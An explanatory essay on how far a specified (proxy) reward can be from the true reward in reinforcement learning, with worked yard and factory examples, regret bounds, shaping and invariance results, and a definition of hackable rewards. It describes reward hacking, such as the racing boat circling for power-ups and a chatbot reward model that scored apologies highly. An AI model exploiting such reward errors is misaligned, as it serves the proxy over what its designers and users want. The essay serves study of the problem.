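# How far a specified reward can be from the true reward, and how to measure the distance

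## What are the specified reward and the true reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions yield the most of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent's task is to make the total large. The function the agent receives is the specified reward, which many papers call the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants.

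The specified reward and the true reward can differ greatly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The power-ups counted towards its specified reward, but the people who trained it wanted it to race. The size of such a gap depends on whether one compares the values of the two reward functions or the behaviour that results from maximising each. Two functions can be close by one measure and far apart by the other.

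### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not also depend on earlier states or actions.

A robot has to cross a yard to reach a gate. From its starting cell it can follow a dirt path through three dirt cells or cut across the lawn through one grass cell. After that first choice it can only go forward, and the run ends at the gate. The cells are the states and the moves are the actions. Every move succeeds with probability one; if the robot's wheels could slip, some transition probabilities would be below one.

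Suppose the true reward is −1 for entering a dirt cell, −6 for entering a grass cell and +10 for reaching the gate. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives *t* steps after the first counts γ^*t* times its face value. With γ = 0.9 the totals are:

- dirt path: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58
- lawn: −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.00

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the discounted total that it collects on average:

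$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The optimal policy is the one with the highest return, in this case the dirt path. Regret is the true return that the agent loses by following some other policy in place of a better one, normally the best:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{true}}(\pi') - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Cutting across the lawn has a regret of 1.58. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start has a return of 3.79 and a regret of 0.79. A reward function's policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by their return under that function, including policies that use a coin toss.

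### Rewards as weighted sums

Much of the theory assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of what the agent does. In the yard, the features are "enters dirt", "enters grass" and "reaches the gate", and their weights are −1, −6 and 10. In symbols, *r*(*s*, *a*) = *w* · φ(*s*, *a*), where φ lists the features and *w* the weights.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this form for highway driving, where the features might record whether the car has collided or is in the middle lane. The paper defined the feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), as the expected discounted sum of each feature under that policy. The policy's expected return is then *w* · μ(π).

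| Route | Dirt | Grass | Gate | Return with weights (−1, −6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt path | 2.71 | 0 | 0.729 | 4.58 |
| Lawn | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.00 |

The counts depend on the policy and the environment, and only the weights depend on what the designer wants. If two policies have counts within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length one or less. An agent that matches an expert's counts therefore does about as well as the expert, even if the expert's weights remain unknown. This is guaranteed only in the environment where the counts match.

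In a problem with finitely many states and actions, each state-action pair can have its own feature. Skalse and colleagues note that every reward function is then linear in the visit counts, so assuming linearity rules out no reward function. The assumption becomes restrictive when the list of features is short, because a property that no feature measures can't be given a weight. Abbeel and Ng allowed for a part of the true reward that their features miss, and showed that the loss relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to the largest value of that part.

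### An ideal that nobody observes

In the best-known illustration of the gap, from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the specified reward is missing a feature. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass, and she tests it on grass and dirt. After deployment the robot meets lava, the terrain classifier that feeds the reward produces a meaningless reading, and the robot may drive straight in. Alice's tests contained no lava, so the robot would have driven the same way in them whether its reward penalised lava heavily or not at all, and she could not have learned from them which of the two rewards she had written.

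Alice wrote her reward by hand, but a specified reward can also be learned, meaning that an algorithm infers it from human data. A learned reward relates to the true reward in the same way as a handwritten one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for instance, uses one definition of a proxy for both.

Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which an algorithm can't use until someone writes it as a function of the states. Experiments on the gap between the specified and true rewards avoid this problem by choosing a function to serve as the true reward. In a traffic simulation, *Correlated Proxies* uses the negative of all vehicles' total commute time. This makes regret measurable, but the experiment then measures the distance to a stand-in for the true reward, and a city's residents might care about more than commute time.

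There may also be no single function to find. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward, is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true, treating a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories. A reward function that depends only on the latest step can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

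- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse option there is some mixture exactly as good as any option in the middle.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

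Ordinary goals can violate these conditions. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness. A goal of the form "maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit" can violate independence. For example, a slow plan that respects the limit beats a fast plan that exceeds it. But if each is mixed half and half with a very safe plan, both mixtures may fall within the limit, and the mixture with the fast plan then wins.

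*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that no Markov reward function can capture some tasks, even in very small problems. Suppose an agent faces two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal as well. No such reward captures "always move in the same direction" on a grid either. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, which is a problem for a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face.

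Some of these failures can be repaired by enlarging the state. If the state includes a memory of earlier actions, a reward can depend on whether the agent repeated itself, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a similar enlargement deals with their example of risk aversion. This does not work for incomparable values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the practical conclusion that writing down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not it did before. "The true reward" is therefore best treated as a modelling device. Theorems about the distance to it assume that such a function exists. When no reward function can express the goal, the resulting error is additional to any distance the theorems measure.

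### Where specified rewards come from

The oldest source is hand design. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walker whose reward combines a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. Somebody has to choose the weights. Abbeel and Ng, who could both drive, did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well, and reported that engineers in practice adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. What the engineer checks is thus behaviour in the training environment, and the weights are whatever happened to pass. (Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on Alice's story, takes this literally and treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.)

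Demonstrations are the second source. A person performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the performance; this is inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, so the algorithm needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward. The common choice is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state in general form. For a demonstration ξ out of a set Ξ of possible ones it reads:

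$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

Here *r*(ξ) is the total reward along the path ξ, and β sets how reliably the person picks paths with high reward. With β = 0, the person chooses at random. With β = 1, a person in the yard acting on the true reward takes the dirt path about 83% of the time, and with β = 5 almost always.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route matched about 79% of the distance driven, against 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. This comparison tests only predicted behaviour, so the drivers' real weights may still differ from the fitted ones. Ziebart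 and colleagues acknowledge that recovering exact weights is an ill-posed problem, because many sets of weights make the same routes optimal, including the set in which every weight is zero.

The third source is comparisons. Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The network's output served as the reward. To connect answers to rewards they used the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

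$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(\xi_2) - r(\xi_1)\big)}$$

It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. It is also the demonstration formula with β = 1 and only two options, so a judge in the yard would again favour the dirt path 83% of the time. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The predicted probability therefore never exceeds 95%.

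The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every clip would not change the answer to any comparison, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward function.

Developers now use the same model to train chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the reward is often a weighted sum of features that the language model computes (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a fairly small Meta model). The people who supply the comparisons disagree with one another, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling their answers can amount to a hidden social welfare function, meaning that it weighs one person's wishes against another's by a rule nobody deliberately chose. It is then unclear whose true reward the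 learned reward is supposed to approximate.

Few researchers think either formula literally describes human judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the logistic model because it yields a simple training procedure, and denies that the model implies human values are scalar or logistic. The more consequential assumption is that the learned reward and the true reward have the same optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that this is tacitly assumed when an agent then maximises the learned reward.

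### Alike on paper and alike in behaviour

We cannot tell from the weights whether that assumption is safe. Suppose four designers write rewards for the robot in the yard. All of them choose −1 for dirt and 10 for the gate, and they differ only in the value they give grass.

Ana writes −4.4 and Ben writes −4.5. The lawn route now has a return of 4.6 under Ana's reward and 4.5 under Ben's, and the dirt path has a return of 4.58 under both. Ana's robot therefore crosses the lawn and Ben's takes the dirt path, although their numbers differ by only 0.1. Carla writes −6 and Dan writes −60, and both of their robots take the dirt path despite the much larger difference.

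The regret of Ana's choice is 1.58 if Carla's reward is the true one and 0.08 if Ben's is. Carla's and Dan's robots take the same route in this yard, but they would not in every yard. If the dirt path were ten cells long, its return would drop to about −3. Carla's robot would then cut across the lawn, for a return of 3, while Dan's would still go the long way round.

Comparing only the best policies can also hide a disagreement between rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean any selection of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its specified reward is 1 for each room. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the specified reward is harmless, because no selection that scores higher under it has a lower true value. If the kitchen is worth 3, the specified reward ranks attic plus bedroom above the kitchen alone, although their true value is only 2.5. Under all of these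 rewards the best policy is to clean the whole house, so the error matters only when the robot falls short of that, for example because its battery runs down after an hour. Anyone defining a formal distance between rewards must therefore choose whether it compares weights, optimal policies or whole policy orderings, and over which environments.

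## Does a small error in the reward's parameters mean a small error in behaviour?

The most direct way to compare two reward functions is to measure the distance between their parameters. If both are weighted sums of the same features, this can be the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. If each is a table with a value for every state and action, it can be the distance between the tables. Neither calculation needs an agent or an environment, so parameter distance is easy to compute, but it does not reflect how an agent will use the reward.

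### Scale and sign

Carla's reward for the robot in the yard has weights of −1 for dirt, −6 for grass and 10 for the gate. Multiplying every weight by 100 makes every policy's return 100 times larger, so the policy ordering stays the same and the robot still takes the dirt path. But the distance between the old and new weights is about 1,159, and a larger multiplier would increase it further.

If we divide Carla's weights by 1,000, the distance between the resulting reward and a copy with every sign reversed is only 0.023. The robot with the scaled-down reward still takes the dirt path, while the robot with the reversed copy has the opposite policy ordering and cuts across the lawn.

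Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) state both cases in general form in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward *R* by a positive constant *c* doesn't change how it ranks policies, but *cR* can be arbitrarily far from *R*. For small positive ε, the rewards ε*R* and −ε*R* can be arbitrarily close, yet they rank policies in opposite order unless *R* is constant.

Roboticists often avoid both problems by comparing only the directions of the weight vectors. Their measure, called alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the true weights *w* and the specified weights *ŵ*:

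$$\alpha(w, \hat w) = \frac{w \cdot \hat w}{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \hat w \rVert}$$

Alignment is 1 for *R* and *cR*, and −1 for ε*R* and −ε*R*, which is the right answer in both cases.

### Nearly the same weights, opposite choices

A specified reward can be closely aligned with the true reward and still lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose a factory machine can either run, which yields 100 units of output and 100 of pollution, or stand idle. The true reward is 1 per unit of output and −1.05 per unit of pollution, but the designer writes −0.95 for pollution.

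| Option | Features | True reward | Specified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | (100, 100) | −5 | 5 |
| Stand idle | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The machine runs when it should stand idle, for a regret of 5, even though the two weight vectors are 0.1 apart, the angle between them is less than three degrees, and their alignment is 0.999. With the same error in the weights, the regret would be 0.05 if running yielded one unit of each feature, and 500 if it yielded 10,000 units of each.

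The same construction works for any two weight vectors that point in different directions, because some combination of features always has positive reward under one and negative reward under the other. An option with enough of that combination makes the regret as large as one likes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove in general that unless the alignment is exactly 1, it puts no limit on how much reward the robot can lose.

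That is a worst case over all possible planning problems, so the paper also examines ordinary ones. In one example, a vehicle moving at constant speed trades off path length against jerk, which is how abruptly its acceleration changes. The user weights the two equally, at (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), are equally good by any parameter measure, each with an alignment of 0.98. For one goal, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. For another, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

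They then drew random weights for three simulated tasks (steering a vehicle among people, driving on a road and serving drinks with a robot arm) and correlated alignment with the share of the achievable reward that the robot collected. Over 1,000 pairings of a user with a planning problem, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45 in every task, and single cases ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some problems almost any weights with an alignment above 0.5 did nearly as well as the true ones, while in others the robot collected less than a quarter of the reward, on a normalised scale, with an alignment of about 0.95. The averages show that better alignment is weak evidence of better behaviour, but we can't infer much from them about very small errors, because most randomly drawn weights are far from the true ones.

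Regret measures behaviour directly and is the quantity one cares about, but it is specific to one planning problem, whereas weights carry over unchanged from one problem to the next. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) computes regret from the trajectories that a planner produces for the two weight vectors. When Wilde and Alonso-Mora compared the reward collected in one problem with the reward collected in others of the same kind, the average correlation was 0.44 for the vehicle, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

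### Regions of weights that give the same plan

The loss jumps like this because a planner often has a limited number of plans to choose from. In the yard, the two routes tie when the weight on grass is −4.42, which is between Ana's −4.4 and Ben's −4.5.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) addresses this question for robots that share a factory floor with people. An operator draws rules on a map, such as areas to avoid, one-way roads and speed limits. Each rule has a hidden weight, which is how much time the robot would have to save to justify breaking it. The robot takes the path with the lowest total of travel time and penalties for breaking rules. Two weight vectors are equivalent if the same path is optimal for both, and the equivalence region of a weight vector is the set of all weight vectors equivalent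 to it.

The boundaries between regions follow from the cost formula. If path *i* takes time *t*ᵢ and φᵢ counts how often it breaks each rule, then paths *i* and *j* tie where

$$(\varphi_i - \varphi_j) \cdot w = t_j - t_i$$

This equation describes a line in the space of weights when there are two rules, and a plane when there are three. An error in the weights has no effect unless it crosses a boundary into another region, in which case the whole path changes. Wilde and colleagues show that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, and report that the regions differ drastically in size. An error of 0.1 may therefore change the path in one part of the space but not in another.

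This matters for learning because an algorithm that asks people questions to shrink the set of possible weights can waste many of its questions. In 180 trials with simulated users, Wilde and colleagues compared a method that removes as much volume of weight space as possible with one designed to rule out whole regions. Within 30 questions, the volume method settled on the right region in 40% of trials, compared with 70% for the region method. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, extended the idea from identical plans to other kinds of equivalence, such as rewards that rank behaviours the same way. Their method outperformed the standard one, which is designed to pin down every parameter, in a synthetic test, an assistive-robot task and a language task.

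Real users also specify weights that don't match their preferences. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, first treated every rule a user drew as unbreakable, then offered faster routes that broke some of those rules. Nearly all users accepted some of these routes, and the robot's performance improved by 14% on average within 20 choices.

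However, an equivalence region is specific to one environment, and its boundaries can change in another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent that has to combine a person's reward over states with a different known reward in each task. If two candidates for the person's reward lead to the same optimal policies in every environment and with every added reward, they can differ only by a constant. So the more varied a reward's uses, the more its exact parameters matter. They also matter when the aim is to understand someone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a wrong reward may be good enough for imitating a person but not for finding out what the person wants.

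### What a small error does guarantee

Parameter distance also has two positive results in its favour. For the first, suppose that the specified reward and the true reward differ by at most *e* on every transition. An error at step *t* counts γ^*t* times its face value, so the two returns of any policy differ by at most

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the specified reward. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

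$$\underbrace{J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{spec}}(\pi^*)}_{\le\, e/(1-\gamma)} + \underbrace{J_{\text{spec}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{spec}}(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{J_{\text{spec}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)}_{\le\, e/(1-\gamma)}$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ under the specified reward. The regret is therefore at most 2*e*/(1 − γ). Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) prove this bound for every starting state and action in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, where they study how well an agent would do on a new task with a policy it had learned for a similar one.

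With γ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1 the bound is 2, and with γ = 0.99 it is 20. An agent's loss can come close to the bound. Suppose the agent must choose one of two jobs to repeat forever. The first has a true reward of 0 per step and a specified reward of 0.1, and the second has a true reward of 0.19 and a specified reward of 0.09. The agent picks the first job and loses 0.19 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.9 when γ = 0.9.

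The loss is usually much smaller than the bound. If Ben's reward is the true one, Ana's is off by 0.1 and the bound is again 2, but the regret is only 0.08 because the robot enters the grass just once. Ana's robot still takes a completely different route from Ben's. A small error on every transition guarantees a small loss, but the behaviour may change entirely.

The second result is for rewards that are linear in the same features. As before, μ(π) stands for a policy's feature expectations, the discounted count of each feature. Then

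$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\big) \le (w - \hat w) \cdot \big(\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\big) \le \lVert w - \hat w \rVert \; \lVert \mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi) \rVert$$

The first inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π\* under the specified weights, so subtracting *ŵ* · (μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)) cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The regret is therefore at most the distance between the weights times the distance between the feature counts of the two policies.

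For Ana and Ben this gives a limit of 0.29, far tighter than 2. In the factory the weights are 0.1 apart and the feature counts 141 apart, so the limit is 14.1, which is above the actual regret of 5. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's theorem is consistent with this limit because the theorem allows feature counts to become arbitrarily large. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching an expert's feature counts relies on the same inequality.

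Computing the limit requires the feature counts of the truly optimal policy, which are unknown. Barreto and colleagues give a version that doesn't need them. If the feature vector of a single step is never longer than φ_max, a policy's feature counts are never longer than φ_max/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2φ_max‖*w* − *ŵ*‖/(1 − γ). They point out that the relationship between weight distance and performance then depends on the designer's choice of features.

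### What the guarantees need

Both results compare the two rewards on one scale. If the specified reward is 100 times the true one, the bounds are enormous although the regret is zero. Abbeel and Ng fix the scale by assumption, with features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A large neural reward model trained on comparisons between a chatbot's responses has no such convention. The comparisons don't determine the level of its scores. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, but left it out of the default configuration. The comparisons don't reliably fix the spread of the scores either. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, stretching all its scores fits the data even better, because the logistic model then gives the recorded preferences a higher probability. The final spread therefore depends partly on when training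 stops. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) identifies another influence unrelated to human preferences, the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses, which biases the training.

The linear bound also requires both rewards to use the same features. A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum, but training changes the features along with the weights, so the weights of two models multiply different quantities. Parameters deeper in the network are even less comparable, because in many common designs one can double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any output. Bounding the features would help little when there are thousands of them. If each of 4,096 features stayed between −1 and 1, the feature vector could still have a length of 64, and a weight error of length 0.1 could shift a score by 6.4. Under the logistic model,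 that shift would turn an even preference into one above 99%.

When a feature is missing, the bound gains a term. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives this term as the largest difference between the true reward and the nearest reward the features can express. Alice's robot has no feature for lava, so the term is about as large as the true penalty for lava, however accurate the weights on dirt and grass are.

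The most demanding condition is that the reward must be accurate on every transition, since *e* is the largest error on any of them. If a reward is wrong by 100 on one transition in a thousand and exact on the rest, its average error is 0.1, but *e* is 100, and an agent may be able to repeat that one transition indefinitely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such an error can have little effect on average accuracy and still be large for every response that exploits it.

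Developers cannot check *e* directly, because that would require knowing the true reward of every possible response. They can, however, train several reward models and see whether they agree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data, and the ten gave widely different scores to one factual answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread could be a constant offset between models, which is harmless. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) avoids this problem by also comparing how models rank responses, since rankings stay the same when a model's scores are all shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. Its 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data, and their rankings agreed much less when the models came from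 different pretraining runs. *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models became less accurate when their inputs were transformed. Extra regularisation during training reduced this loss of accuracy, though not on safety prompts, which the training data did not explicitly include.

Banerjee and colleagues also simulated an agent choosing among three options. The estimated reward for each option was the true reward plus random noise, which was much larger for some options than for others. An agent that trusted the estimates equally had a 39% chance of doing worse than one that chose at random. When it gave less weight to the noisier estimates, the chance fell to 0.15%. The simulation gave the agent the size of the noise for each option, but a developer has to estimate it, for instance from how much several models disagree. That estimate would not reflect an error that all the models share.

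## When do two different rewards ask for the same behaviour?

Many differences between reward functions have no effect on what an agent does, and a useful measure of distance should ignore them. Which differences those are depends on how much of the behaviour has to stay the same. Researchers use three standards, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The two rewards have the same optimal policies in one environment.
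- They have the same policy ordering in one environment.
- They have the same optimal policies under any transition function, that is, wherever the actions happen to lead.

Carla's and Dan's rewards, which assign −6 and −60 to grass, meet both one-environment standards in the original yard, where the robot chooses once between two routes. They fail the strongest standard because the two robots take different routes when the dirt path is ten cells long.

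### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant meets all three standards. Potential shaping does too, although it can make a reward look completely different. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

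$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At each step, we subtract the potential of the state the agent leaves from the reward and add the discounted potential of the state it enters. For example, we can apply this to Carla's reward for the yard, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2 for the start; 4, 6 and 8 for the three dirt cells; 10 for the grass; and 0 for the gate.

| Move | Carla's reward | Shaped reward |
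|---|---|---|
| Start to first dirt cell | −1 | 0.6 |
| First to second dirt cell | −1 | 0.4 |
| Second to third dirt cell | −1 | 0.2 |
| Third dirt cell to gate | 10 | 2 |
| Start to grass | −6 | 1 |
| Grass to gate | 10 | 0 |
| **Return of the dirt path** | 4.58 | 2.58 |
| **Return of the lawn route** | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Under the shaped reward the robot earns more for stepping onto the grass than for stepping onto the dirt. Yet the dirt path still wins, and by the same 1.58 as before, because both returns have fallen by exactly 2, the potential of the start. The other potentials cancel. The robot receives γ^*t* times a state's potential when it arrives there and pays the same amount when it leaves, so over a path of *T* steps only the two ends remain:

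$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The term for the last state is zero if the run ends in a state with zero potential, like the gate, and shrinks towards zero if the run never ends. That leaves only the potential of the starting state, which the agent's policy can't influence. If the start is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the possible starting states, as Skalse and colleagues prove in their paper on STARC.

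The condition on final states matters. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that adding the same constant to every reward is a kind of shaping in a problem that never ends. It is not shaping in the yard, where the task ends. Subtracting 2 from the reward for every move lowers the return of the four-move dirt path more than that of the two-move lawn route. The returns become −2.30 and −0.80, so the robot crosses the lawn.

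The penalty for leaving a state also matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that rewarded an agent for moving closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away. Stepping back and forth between two cells could give an agent a discounted total of about 2, which is comparable to the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

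A third kind of change, redistribution over next states, depends on the environment. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that when it heads for the first dirt cell it ends up on the grass one time in ten. Under Carla's reward this move earns −1 on dirt and −6 on grass, an average of −1.5. A reward of 0 for reaching the dirt and −15 for slipping onto the grass has the same average, so every policy keeps its return. In general, two rewards differ by redistribution if, for every state and action,

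$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

where the average is over the next states that the environment's transition function allows. A transition with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so its reward can take any value. In Alice's tests, where no move led into lava, any change to the reward for entering lava was a redistribution of this kind.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

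| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy ordering in one environment | Positive scaling, shaping, redistribution |
| Behaviour under any transition function | Positive scaling, shaping |

The weakest standard allows far more than the other two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly how much. Choose any function ψ to be the new value of each state. The new reward *R*₂ has the same optimal policies as the original reward *R*₁ if, for some such ψ,

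$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under *R*₁. Optimal actions must earn just enough to reach the chosen value and every other action must earn less, but it does not matter how much less. The new reward can therefore rank the inferior actions in any order.

Under the strongest standard, which Skalse and Abate study, two rewards must give the same preferences between all probability distributions over trajectories that begin in the same state. Two rewards meet this standard if and only if they differ by scaling and shaping, and they then agree on every policy under every transition function. Ng, Harada and Russell had already shown a related result, that adding anything other than shaping to a reward changes the optimal policy in some environments.

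### Why good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence

A common way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues give an example of an error this check can miss. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so watching it doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

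The two rewards in this example have the same optimal policy but different orderings. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. Even if A stays reachable, learning may stop before it finds the best policy, so the paper on invariance suggests that preserving the whole ordering may be prudent.

Changing how reliably actions work can also reveal a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which keeps to the middle row. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off the bottom edge of the route and a penalty of 1 for walking along the top row. When the risk of slipping is significant, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row, so the two rewards no longer share an optimal policy. (In a simplified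 version with one detour, penalised by 1, and one possible fall, penalised by 4, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of falling exceeds one in four.) A test on a grid without slipping could not reveal this difference, but the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose puts the two rewards 0.27 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two rewards that order all policies the same way in one environment may order them differently in another. In the yard where the robot slips one time in ten, suppose that heading for the first dirt cell earns 97 if the robot reaches the dirt and −888 if it slips onto the grass. The average is still −1.5, so in this yard the reward orders all policies exactly as Carla's does. In a wetter yard, where the robot slips one time in five, the average falls to −100 and the robot crosses the lawn, although the dirt path is still better under Carla's reward.

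The paper on invariance proves that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, even slightly, a redistribution of reward among next states that is harmless in one environment can give an action any average reward in the other. This is a worst case, and the closer the two environments are, the more extreme the rewards have to be. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

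Shaping has a similar weakness if the discount factor changes, because the potentials cancel only when the discount factor matches the γ in the shaping formula. With γ = 0.4, Carla's original reward still favours the dirt path (−0.92 against −2), but the shaped version in the table, built for γ = 0.9, now favours the lawn (1 against 0.92). Skalse and Abate show that in any environment where actions make a difference, even a tiny change in the discount factor can have this effect for a suitable potential.

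This limits what anyone can conclude from a reward that has worked well in training. The limit also applies to inverse reward design, which uses good behaviour in the training environment as its evidence about the true reward.

### Unhackable rewards

A specified reward doesn't need to match the true policy ordering exactly in order to be harmless. It might treat two policies as equal although one is better, as long as it never ranks the worse one higher. In the paper with the cleaning robot, Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A specified reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

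$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{spec}}(\pi)>J_{\text{spec}}(\pi')$$

A specified reward and a true reward are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the specified return lowers the true return. A constant reward is trivially unhackable because every policy has the same return under it.

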